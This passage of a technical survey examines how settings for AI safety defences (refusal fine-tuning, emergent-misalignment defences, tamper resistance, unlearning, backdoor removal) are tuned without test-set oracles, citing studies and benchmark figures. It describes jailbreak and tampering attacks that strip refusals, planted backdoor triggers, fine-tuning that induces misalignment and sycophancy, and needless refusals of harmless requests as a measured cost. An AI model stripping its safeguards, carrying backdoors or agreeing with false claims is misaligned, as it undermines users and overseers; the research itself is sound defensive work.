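Some studies do not use the final score to choose when to stop training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) stops at 300 training steps for the main comparison and extends some runs to 1,000 steps to see whether the loss of safety persists. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes stopping rules that the researchers registered in advance and a limit on needless refusals that excluded some later versions of a model. A developer could use either approach without knowing future requests.

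### Which data chose those settings

Kim and colleagues compared the settings by plotting usefulness against the attack success rate on harmful prompts. They use the same measure to report the drop from 16 to 4.6 percent. They describe no separate validation set, so they appear to have chosen the settings using the same 520 prompts as the headline result.

Luck can explain only a small part of the improvement. With 520 prompts, a measured rate of 4.6 percent has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Picking the best of a few dozen runs might therefore lower the measured rate by about two points, but the rate fell by more than 11 points.

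Kim and colleagues also tested whether the settings help with other kinds of harmful request. They used further benchmarks and two more models, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, each with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows the change from the usual settings to the tuned ones. Lower is better in the first three columns of results.

| Model | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, SafetyInstruct | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
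|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 8.6% → 5.0% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5% → 74.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 30.6% → 6.2% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6% → 80.0% |
| Phi 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 14.9% → 2.0% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9% → 77.6% |

The tuned settings helped on all three benchmarks of harmful requests, so they did not merely fit AdvBench. In the Llama model, however, they removed 71 percent of the unsafe answers on AdvBench but only 15 percent on WildJailbreak, which contains prompts designed to get around refusals. All three models also answered fewer harmless requests, and the Llama model became slightly worse on a fourth benchmark, which measures toxic language.

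These results do not measure a selection gap, because nobody tuned the settings on WildJailbreak to provide a comparison. Other settings might have done better there, or WildJailbreak might be harder. AdvBench is public, so a deployer could repeat this search. As with the WMDP questions, the mistake would be to treat a score on the tuning prompts as an estimate of safety on all harmful requests.

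### When the judge is wrong

Kim and colleagues counted an AdvBench answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "Hello!", which a harmful answer could easily contain. GPT-4o's harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell with tuning, from 1.59 to 1.34, so the improvement does not depend only on this list.

Language models used as judges make mistakes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in a data set used to train such judges are labelled "unharmful". Training on these data rewards a judge for treating the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. If the same judge is used to choose the settings and to give the final score, the search can favour settings that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the final score will not reveal this.

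The two kinds of judge can also disagree widely. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase list with a language model on answers to 500 harmful prompts, asking only whether each answer was a refusal. The two agreed on 88 percent of the answers from a model with one defence, and there the language model made most of the mistakes, often by labelling a harmful answer as a refusal. They agreed on 65 percent of the answers from a model with another defence. Most of those disagreements were evasive answers, such as a claim not to understand the question, which the phrase list counted as compliance because they contained no refusal phrase. A developer can find out which judge to trust for a given model by hand-checking a sample of the disagreements.

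### An untuned baseline can flatter a new method

Kim and colleagues also proposed a method of their own. As training proceeds, it keeps a running average of the parameters:

θ_avg(t) = η θ_avg(t − 1) + (1 − η) θ(t)

Here θ(t) is the parameters after step t, and η controls how much weight the earlier average keeps. The averaging should prevent sudden changes that erase refusals.

They compared this method with fine-tuning at the usual settings and at tuned settings. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to the 520 prompts after fine-tuning on three data sets, the last of which is designed to make models obedient.

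| Fine-tuning data | Usual settings | Tuned settings | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Absolutely Obedient Agent | 45.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Dolly, averaging beats tuned fine-tuning by 1.9 points, or ten prompts out of 520, which could be chance. Comparing only the first and last columns would make averaging seem to prevent 13 points of harm. Tuning alone achieves about two thirds of the improvement on Alpaca and all of it on the obedience data.

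Averaging may still be worth using. It avoids a long search over the other settings, and all three models answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts with it than with tuned fine-tuning. But averaging has its own setting, η. The headline result for Dolly matches η = 0.25, which Kim and colleagues call the best trade-off among three values they compared on the same two scores. Which method is safer also depends on the benchmark. On AdvBench, the Qwen model gave far fewer unsafe answers with averaging than with tuning (3.1 against 13.3 percent), but on WildJailbreak it gave slightly more (70.6 against 66.7 percent).

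The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparing a heavily tuned method with one at default settings measures tuning effort as much as quality. In studies of refusal, it is often hard to tell how much tuning the rival methods received. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, lists one set of values for each of seven rival defences and uses it in every experiment. This is transparent and easy to repeat, but some of those defences might have done better with settings chosen for each task, and it is unknown whether that would have changed the ranking.

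### Preserving alignment with a few hundred examples

A developer can also try to protect a model's behaviour during fine-tuning by giving it some examples of good behaviour. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when the examples, which it calls proxy data, cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow subject starts to misbehave on others. They wanted the model to learn the medical behaviour, as a stand-in for a useful skill, but stay well behaved elsewhere. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as proxy data. For the final test, they asked the model broad questions on other subjects.

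They compared seven methods:

| Method | How it uses the proxy data or protects the model |
|---|---|
| Mixing | adds the proxy examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | penalises changes in the model's predictions on the proxy examples |
| Representation constraint | penalises changes in its internal activations on those examples |
| Gradient projection | removes the part of each training step that conflicts with the proxy examples |
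| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones |
| Safe LoRA | restricts parameter changes to directions associated with earlier safety training |
| O-LoRA | keeps the parameter changes for the task and for alignment separate |

Simply mixing in the proxy examples did not help, and slightly reduced good behaviour on the broad questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between good behaviour and learning the medical task, though neither removed the conflict.

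The second experiment trained the small model Gemma-2b-it on data without any bad behaviour. In the data, users asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, or proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the response always confirmed it. After training, the model was better at arithmetic but also more likely to agree with false statements, including ones about medicine and capital cities. Azarbal and colleagues counted agreement with a false statement only if the model could answer the question correctly when asked directly.

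The proxy data here were examples of the model correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and independence. The KL penalty and the representation constraint were also promising, but results varied considerably across six training runs. Proxy data helped mainly with related subjects. The model avoided agreeing with false claims about greatest common divisors only when the proxy data included corrections on that topic.

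A toy experiment shows why proxy data can also be a poor selection signal. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points based on an accompanying word, then changed the rule for words about positive emotions. The model learned the new rule but forgot the old one for every other category of word. When they added one word from another category to the training data, the model usually got that word right but still failed on others in the same category. Someone who tested only the added word would wrongly conclude that the model had fully recovered the old rule.

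For each method with an adjustable setting, the main result is a curve of task performance against alignment on the held-out questions. A developer has to choose one point on that curve without seeing the held-out scores, as with the frontiers that Shkabrii and colleagues drew for unlearning. Azarbal and colleagues did not test how well someone could choose that point from the proxy data alone, so the selection gap remains unmeasured.

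### Carrying settings over to a larger model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) studied a similar problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They found their methods "highly sensitive" to the settings. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they tried five weights for a KL penalty, five strengths of a steering vector applied during training, and four amounts of added safety data. They chose values that balanced several goals, including low misalignment on general questions.

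The main test of general behaviour has 24 prompts, made from eight questions in three formats. Kaczér and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the settings, so they may have used the same questions for both. But they then applied the settings, without further tuning, to a model with 32 billion parameters, which shows how the settings work for someone who copies them.

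The table averages the published results for four fine-tuning data sets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice). "Misalignment prevented" is measured on general questions. "Task behaviour kept" is how much of the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data the model still shows, relative to fine-tuning without protection. That behaviour stands in for what a customer wants the model to learn, as in the medical experiment above.

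| Method and setting | Misalignment prevented, 7B | Misalignment prevented, 32B | Task behaviour kept, 7B | Task behaviour kept, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 92% | 93% | 49% | 37% |
| Steering during training, strength 5 | 97% | 98% | 53% | 24% |
| Selected safety data, 5% added | 94% | 87% | 102% | 91% |

For the larger model, the steering strength seems too high and the amount of safety data too low. Raising the added safety data to 50 percent again reduced misalignment substantially. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

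The tuning data also did not reveal some side effects. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the smaller model on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, it solved about 30 percent of the easiest problems after ordinary fine-tuning but none after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. A provider who tuned the penalty only on the four misalignment data sets would not have discovered this.

The method in the last row chooses safety examples with the help of deliberately misaligned models. For each candidate example, let L_mis be the average error of the misaligned models and L_al the error of the aligned one. The score is

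s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents extreme values. A high score marks an answer that is natural for the aligned model but surprising for the misaligned ones. A provider can compute this, because they can train the misaligned models themselves.

Kaczér and colleagues left out the subject under test when they trained those models. To protect against bad medical advice, for example, they used models misaligned by code, legal and security data. They therefore tested their choice of examples on an unseen subject, although they may not have tested the choice of 5 percent that way. Compared with the same amount of randomly chosen safety data, the selected examples reduced general misalignment from 4.4 to 1.5 percent on the medical data and from 2.3 to 0.8 percent on the legal data. They filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent.

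### Equal searches for five defences

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP to make refusals harder to remove from models whose parameters are public. Their main comparison uses each defence's default settings. In an appendix, they also gave INSEP and four other defences 100 trials each on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They could not afford the full evaluation for every trial, so the search maximised a cheaper score:

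U = ⅙ [(1 − h₁) + (1 − h₂) + (1 − o) + κ + δ + a]

Here h₁ and h₂ measure harm under two attacks, o is the share of harmless requests the model refuses, κ is the share of coherent answers, δ is the share that address the question, and a is accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. The full score instead averages harm over five attacks. It multiplies safety by the worst of the three answer-quality measures and by the share of MMLU accuracy the model retains.

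The table shows the full score, where higher is better. The default results average three training runs, while the others come from one run each.

| Defence | What it does | Default settings | Ranked first by the search | Best of the search's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | weakens the internal signal that tampering relies on | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.949 |
| AMRA | disguises internal signs of refusal | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
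| ART | trains the model to refuse under simulated tampering | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| RR | redirects internal representations of harmful requests | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| ReFAT | trains the model to refuse when part of its refusal signal is missing | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

With default settings, INSEP leads the next best of these five defences by 0.257. When each defence uses its top-ranked trial from the search, the lead shrinks to 0.068, so much of INSEP's advantage over the untuned rivals came from their settings. The search budgets were equal, but INSEP had eight settings to search and the others had four or five.

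For INSEP and RR, the trial that the search ranked first was not the best of the top three, so a developer who trusted the ranking would have missed the better trial. The differences of 0.138 and 0.287 look like selection gaps. The three missing attacks probably do not explain them, because calculating U from the published final measurements gives the same top trial as the full score for all five defences. The search must therefore have measured some models differently from the final evaluation, perhaps because its measurements were noisy.

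The search also relies on resistance to two attacks to predict resistance to the other three. This failed for RR's best trial, whose harm scores were 0.02 and 0.01 under the two attacks in the search but 0.82 under one of the others. The full score averages over attacks, which obscures much of this weakness. If it used only the most harmful attack, this trial would score about 0.16 instead of 0.763, while INSEP's best trial would still score about 0.93.

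The choice of attacks may also have favoured INSEP, because its training includes a form of one of the two attacks in the search. Brugere and colleagues also chose INSEP's training data partly by average harm over their attack suite, measured on a smaller model. That choice probably made little difference, because the leading combinations of data had nearly equal scores.

### Testing on harms and attacks left out of tuning

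A fairer test excludes some kinds of harm or attack from tuning. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports part of such a test for a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. The researchers trained the defence on one type of harmful prompt at a time and measured the model's average rejection rate for attacks.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests needlessly refused |
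|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written attack prompts | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Machine-generated attack prompts | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three types | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests worked almost as well as training on all three types, which is encouraging for developers who cannot foresee attacks. But the researchers kept all other training settings the same as in the version trained on all three types, so knowledge of the other attacks could still have influenced those settings.

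In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) held out stronger attacks instead. They used 40-trial searches to tune two defences against a mild form of tampering, then tested them against both mild and strong forms. In the best case, tuning reduced one defence's harm score under mild tampering from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under strong tampering, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. Good results under mild tampering therefore gave no assurance about strong tampering. Attackers can also adapt to a defence once they know how it works, so testing against even a varied set of known attacks may overstate its safety.

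No study seems to have measured the selection gap for refusal training. The closest measurement is for a separate classifier that detects harmful prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares the version of the classifier with the best validation score against the version with the best test score on each of six tasks. The two versions differed by about 0.008 or less in F1, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, on five of the tasks, and by 0.019 on toxic language, where the classifier was poor in any case. Choosing among saved versions of one classifier is easier than choosing the data mix, penalty and learning rate for a model that has to refuse some requests and answer others.

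Researchers could measure the gap for refusal training by choosing settings on some categories of harm, choosing them again on the test categories, and comparing the results on fresh prompts. They would have to separate the categories carefully, because one request can belong to several. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to do this for pruning, a method that removes parameters. A language model labeled each request with every category that applied, and the paper's researchers then removed the remaining overlaps by hand. They ran the experiment only if at least 50 examples were left, because pruning with fewer often damaged the model's general ability.

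## Ways to tune with only what a deployer has

Researchers can find out what a safety method would do for a deployer by taking six steps in order:

1. List what the deployer has, such as the model's parameters, earlier versions of the model, data, labels and computing time. Anything else counts as an oracle.
2. Fix the search space, and give every method the same number of trials. Trials that the researchers ran while developing their own method count towards its total.
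3. Choose a setting for each method by a deployable signal, following a rule written down beforehand.
4. Open the oracle once, after these choices are final, and score every candidate with it.
5. Report the deployable pick, the oracle pick and the selection gap, with its uncertainty.
6. Allow the answer that no setting can be certified.

Dorna and colleagues largely followed the first three steps when they tuned eight unlearning methods without a retrained model. The fourth step requires a score for every candidate, because the oracle's pick can't be identified without them. It also helps to split the oracle's test data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, then choose the oracle's pick on one part and score both picks on the other.

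One search gives only one estimate. To measure the uncertainty in the gap, researchers have to repeat the whole search with new random seeds and, if possible, new forget sets or triggers.

The last step requires a minimum standard as well as a ranking, because a ranking always produces a winner, even if every candidate is bad. When Yang and Yeung applied their recalibrated marks to unlearned models, no candidate passed in 30 of 45 cells.

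### Two methods that change places

In this invented example, researchers compare unlearning methods A and B at four settings each. The deployable score is computed from the forget and retain sets. The true score measures how close the result is to a retrained model. Higher is better for both scores.

| Setting | A, deployable score | A, true score | B, deployable score | B, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
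| 1 | 70 | 52 | 66 | 68 |
| 2 | 74 | 61 | 72 | 74 |
| 3 | 69 | 83 | 71 | 76 |
| 4 | 55 | 40 | 64 | 70 |

When tuned with an oracle, both methods use setting 3, and A beats B by 83 to 76. When tuned with the deployable score, both use setting 2, and B beats A by 74 to 61. The selection gap is 22 points for A and 2 for B. The deployable score hardly helps A, since picking a setting at random would give an average true score of 59.

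Suppose the researchers run the whole search five times, and the gaps for A are 22, 15, 30, 9 and 24 points. The mean is 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 30. If the gaps for B are 2, 5, 0, 3 and 0, the mean is 2 and the interval runs from about −1 to 5. A's gap is clearly above zero, but B's could be zero.

If the researchers had also required a deployable score of at least 75, neither method would have had an acceptable setting, and they should have reported that instead of naming a winner.

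### Substitutes for an oracle

The hardest step is finding a deployable signal that ranks settings in nearly the same order as the oracle. There are five main substitutes:

| Substitute | What the deployer needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap surrogate score | examples of what to remove and what to keep | the fault survives in a form that the score does not measure |
| Settings carried over | a similar task, or a smaller model | the best setting changes with the model or the data |
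| Planted test case | a copy of the model and a failure to plant in it | the hidden failure is harder to remove than the planted one |
| Tuning on some failures, testing on others | several known kinds of failure | the next failure is unlike all of them |
| Estimated retrained model | the training data and many training runs | the estimate is wrong for some examples, or takes too much computing |

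### Tuning on a cheap score

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, used a surrogate because one pass of their final evaluation cost about $180, and they ran that evaluation only on the finished models. They were testing ATWU, an unlearning method that learns which words in a text carry the information to be removed. In the final evaluation, a language model judged the answers to several paraphrases of each question, and it counted as a failure if any paraphrase recovered the fact. The net score was the percentage reduction in recovered facts minus the percentage loss on retained questions.

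A deployer could do all of this tuning. The tuning score was extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set. On TOFU, each method had 50 trials on a 1-billion-parameter model, starting from the settings its inventors recommended.

The surrogate could be badly wrong. ATWU and FUNDIAL, a method that targets nouns, scored almost the same on it (0.717 and 0.712), but their net scores from the judge were 78.1 and 35.4. Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that gives the whole original answer except the last word counts as having forgotten it completely.

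Across the published scores, the rank correlation between surrogate and net score was about 0.45 for 13 methods on the small model, 0.75 for nine methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.88 for eight methods on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures. The RWKU surrogate used the benchmark's own test questions, which may partly explain the closer agreement. A deployer would have to write such questions.

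These correlations are across different methods, but the surrogate was used to choose among settings of the same method. Yüce and colleagues judged only one setting per method in each experiment, so the selection gap is unknown. A deployer who can run the judge a few times could use the surrogate to make a shortlist and the judge to choose from it. In Brugere and colleagues' search for refusal defences, the best of the top three trials was not always the one ranked first.

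The equal search changed the standing of one method, RMU, which had done poorly on TOFU in an earlier comparison. Here its net score on the larger model was 85.9, the third highest of the nine methods. ATWU had the highest, 91.7. The search selected layer 4 for RMU, the lowest layer in its range, so a wider range might have raised the score further.

ATWU may have had more tuning than its rivals. Its selected settings on TOFU are all round numbers, such as 0.50, 3.00 and 7.00, while most of its rivals' settings are not. This may mean the search kept a starting configuration that the researchers had already tuned by hand, but the paper does not document this.

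### Carrying settings over

Yüce and colleagues lacked the resources to run 50 trials on the larger model, so they kept the settings from the small one and searched again only for the learning rate, with five trials per method. They did all their tuning on the task of forgetting 20 authors and used the same settings to forget 10 authors and 2 authors.

This worked for some methods but not for JensUn, which trains with a bounded variant of the KL divergence. In the table, forgetting and damage are percentages relative to the original model.

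| Model | Authors to forget | Forgetting | Damage to retained answers | Net score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 98.0 | 15.3 | 82.8 | 0.537 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 0.161 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 33.3 | 3.5 | 29.8 | 0.304 |
| 8 billion | 20 | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 0.910 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 99.0 | 10.7 | 88.3 | 0.891 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.092 |

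The same settings destroyed knowledge the small model was meant to keep when it had to forget 10 authors, and made the large model forget almost nothing when it had to forget 2. Each run made ten passes through the data, so a smaller forget set meant fewer training steps. This could explain why the large model forgot so little, but not the damage to the small model.

The surrogate was low in all three bad cases, so a deployer who computed it after copying the settings would have known to search again. Deployers can still use a surrogate to detect that a copied setting has failed, even if it is too crude for choosing between two good methods.

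After JensUn made the large model forget 20 authors, a judge preferred the model's answers to everyday requests over the original's only 11 percent of the time. Neither the surrogate nor the net score revealed this further problem, but a deployer can check for it with the same comparison, which needs only ordinary requests and a judge.

### Mixing finished models instead of tuning again

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, tried to replace most of the search with weight interpolation, which means averaging the parameters of finished models. Wang and colleagues' earlier procedure mixed an unlearned model with the original. The new one, EfficientSoup, adds a second unlearned model:

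1. Run the unlearning method twice at its recommended settings, with different random seeds.
2. Mix the better result with the original model. Try a proportion, move towards whichever side scores better, and repeat, as in a binary search.
3. Mix the best model so far with the other unlearned model in the same way.

The selection signal is

D = 100 × √(E_forget² + (1 − E_retain)²)

where E is extraction strength on the forget or retain set. D is 0 for a model that cannot reproduce any forgotten answer and reproduces every retained one. A deployer can compute it without a retrained model.

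On TOFU, EfficientSoup took about 70 percent less computing time than a search with seven training runs. For the method NPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, one run took 20.5 minutes, a full evaluation 2.7 minutes and a check of extraction strength about 3 seconds. EfficientSoup took 44 minutes for two runs, some quick checks and one full evaluation, and the search took 146 minutes. Nearly all of the saving came from training two models instead of seven.

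The mixed model also had a higher overall score than the tuned one in all 42 combinations of method and model, by 0.7 to 38 percent. That score includes extraction strength, so it favours models selected by that measure, but a separate judge of answer quality, not used in the selection, also rated the mixed model higher in 41 of the 42 cases. The tuned model came from a fairly small search, however, and 50 trials per method might have found better settings.

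Extraction strength also does not detect gibberish, as Dorna and colleagues had pointed out. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the tuned version of a method called WGA had one of the highest overall scores, 8.21, but the judge gave its answers to questions about the forgotten authors 0.37, compared with 6.25 for the original model's answers. Mixing raised that score only to 2.89. A deployer who used D alone would not know that the answers had become so poor.

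On WMDP and MUSE, Yang and colleagues had no quick proxy, so they used the benchmarks' own scores both to choose the mixture and to report the result. EfficientSoup still saved about 60 percent of the computing time. They also used these scores to choose the tuned models, so comparing those models with the mixture is reasonably fair, but the reported scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

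Another version, PerformanceSoup, is for people who have finished a search. It adds candidates to the mixture from best to worst, gives better ones more weight, and drops any that make D worse. With seven candidates on a 7-billion-parameter model, D was 43 for this mixture and 80 for a plain average of all seven. Mixing therefore still needs a signal for selecting candidates. Training loss cannot provide one, because it kept changing in the same direction while the balance of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

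### Planted failures and failures held back

A deployer who plants a failure has a test case with a known answer. Li and colleagues tuned their backdoor detector on a planted trigger, and it then found most backdoors with other triggers. The evidence for removal is less encouraging. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removing the planted "Bob" backdoor barely affected another backdoor that made the model write in French.

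A deployer can plant several different failures in separate copies of the model and choose the mildest setting that removes all of them. Because the hardest failure to remove determines the strength, this will sometimes reduce ordinary ability more than necessary, but the deployer can measure the loss in ability. They can then check the setting by planting another kind of failure that was not used in the tuning. If that failure remains, they have good reason not to certify the setting.

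A company that fine-tunes models can tune an unlearning method in a similar way. It picks some harmless records as a practice forget set, retrains once without them, and tunes the method to match the retrained model. It can then use the same settings for real deletion requests. The retrained model isn't an oracle reference, because the company has it. The weakness is that the settings may not suit real requests. The JensUn results show that settings can carry over badly even between forget sets of the same kind.

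When several real kinds of failure are known, researchers can tune on some and test on the rest. Ideally, they rotate the kinds so that each is left out of tuning once, and report the worst result as well as the average. In Brugere and colleagues' study, one defence looked fairly good on average over five attacks, even though one of those attacks almost always defeated it.

Held-back failures are more useful for scoring a method than for choosing its settings. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison of image classifiers, choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out domain gave worse results than ordinary validation. Each run that leaves out a domain also trains on less data than the final model will, so its best settings may be different. If researchers keep adjusting a method after seeing its results on a held-back failure, that failure becomes part of the tuning data.

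### Estimating the retrained model

The most ambitious substitute is to predict the retrained model's outputs without training it. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They describe the underlying difficulty as missing targets, because without a retrained model nobody knows what loss each deleted example should end up with. The right time to stop also differs between examples, so any single stopping time will be too early for some and too late for others.

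Their solution uses datamodels, which predict a model's output on an example x from the list of examples it was trained on. For a training set S′, a linear datamodel predicts

f̂(x, S′) = β₀ + Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in S′

The weight β_i(x) estimates how much training on example i changes a classifier's output on x. To find the weights, the researchers trained many classifiers on random halves of the training data, recorded each one's output on x, and fitted a regression that penalises nonzero weights.

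Once the weights are known, predicting the effect of deletion takes only subtraction. If f(x) is the current model's output and F the forget set, the predicted output after retraining is

h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in F

Suppose the score for the correct class leads the others by 5.0 on one picture, and the three deleted pictures have weights of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The weights sum to 3.0, so the predicted lead after retraining is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the original classifier until its outputs matched these predictions on the deleted pictures and on a sample of the retained ones.

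The method needs the complete training data and the original training procedure. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 classifiers for their main results, though 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Training on half the data takes about half the time, so 1,000 such models need about as much computing as 500 full trainings. A company that expects fewer than 500 deletion requests would use less computing by retraining for each one. The paper's main efficiency figures exclude this training because it is done only once and the same datamodels can serve many requests.

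TRAK, another way to estimate the weights, needed about a thousandth of the computing. It matched less well, but still better than earlier unlearning methods. Even the least demanding of these techniques need at least roughly as much computing as training the original model. The researchers tested only classifiers with few classes, and they expect language models to need further techniques to limit the computing required.

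To measure how closely the method matched the true oracle, they compared 100 unlearned classifiers with 100 retrained ones. For each picture, they calculated the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins for the correct class, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to about 12. They also fine-tuned classifiers on a retrained model's real outputs to see how well the last stage could work with perfect predictions. These classifiers closely matched the retrained models, and the fine-tuning took less than 5 percent of the compute needed for retraining. Fine-tuning on the datamodels' predictions instead worked nearly as well.

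The match was imperfect. The largest deviations were on a minority of retained pictures, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned classifiers were also 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than the retrained ones.

Georgiev and colleagues tuned the rival methods separately for each forget set, choosing the settings with the best KL score. Computing that score requires retrained models, which a deployer does not have, but using it this way favours the rivals. For their own method, they ran an initial search, possibly using the same score, and then kept most settings fixed across forget sets.

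They used the predicted outputs only as training targets. A deployer with datamodels could also use them to rank candidates from any other unlearning method, but nobody seems to have tested how large the selection gap would be. Having targets also made tuning easier. SCRUB, an earlier method, worked acceptably only within a narrow range of learning rates, while fine-tuning on a retrained model's outputs worked over a much wider range.

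Dolgova and Stich made a faster estimate with the small network they trained on pictures resembling the deleted couches. The network recognised 47.9 percent of the deleted pictures, compared with 47.4 percent for the retrained model. The whole method took 227 seconds, while retraining took 1,559.

They chose how many similar pictures to use partly with the gradient-ascent test and partly by varying the number from 100 to 2,700 and watching how the small network's predictions for the deleted couches changed. With too few pictures, all of them were couches, and the network called everything a couch. With too many, less relevant pictures entered and its predictions began to shift with each increase. They settled on 1,000 and only then compared the small network's predictions with the retrained model's. The difference had fallen sharply as the number of pictures grew and then levelled off, which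 supports their choice. They did not report a selection gap.

They did use test data for one choice, picking the saved version of the original CIFAR-100 classifier that had the highest test accuracy. Every unlearning method started from that classifier, so this probably had little effect on the comparison.

The estimate worked less well when they deleted 90 percent of the couches instead of half. The retrained model recognised 98.8 percent of the couches left in the training data, but the unlearned one recognised only 75.6 percent. An estimate can also retain information about the deleted data. When they trained the small network on the original classifier's internal features instead of on the pictures, it recognised 98.5 percent of the deleted couches, because those features still contained information about them.

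### Objections to tuning without an oracle

Researchers sometimes defend oracle tuning because it shows what a method could achieve. That is a reason to publish the oracle pick alongside the deployable one. In the invented example, the oracle pick shows that method A has a good setting, so a better selection signal for A would be worth looking for. Until someone finds one, a deployer should use B.

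A second objection is that this takes too much extra work. Choosing by a deployable signal requires no more training runs than choosing by an oracle, but scoring every candidate with the oracle and repeating the search to estimate the uncertainty do add work. Researchers with a small budget could do both on a small model and report only the deployable pick for the large one. Deployers do not have to measure the gap between the two picks, but they still have to run their own search, and mixing finished models can reduce the work involved.

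Small validation sets are also noisy. If 27 settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. This noise does little harm if the settings really are equally good, as long as the final score comes from fresh examples. Large differences between settings are easier to detect, which may be why tuning on a few hundred medical images still helped in Huang and colleagues' study. A deployer can reduce the risk of choosing a worse setting by chance by testing fewer settings and using the same examples for all of them.

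The most serious objection is that tuning with a poor surrogate can be worse than not tuning. In Nagarsekar and colleagues' protein experiments, a score that favoured low activity selected networks that had almost stopped responding to their inputs. Suppose the recommended setting for method A in the invented example were setting 3. A deployer who kept it would get a true score of 83, while one who tuned carefully by the deployable score would get 61. Including the recommended setting in the search does not prevent this, because the surrogate can still rank another setting above it. Researchers should therefore also report the recommended setting's true score. If that setting often beats the one chosen by the deployable score, on tasks that the method's inventors did not use to choose their recommendation, deployers are better off keeping it until someone finds a better signal.
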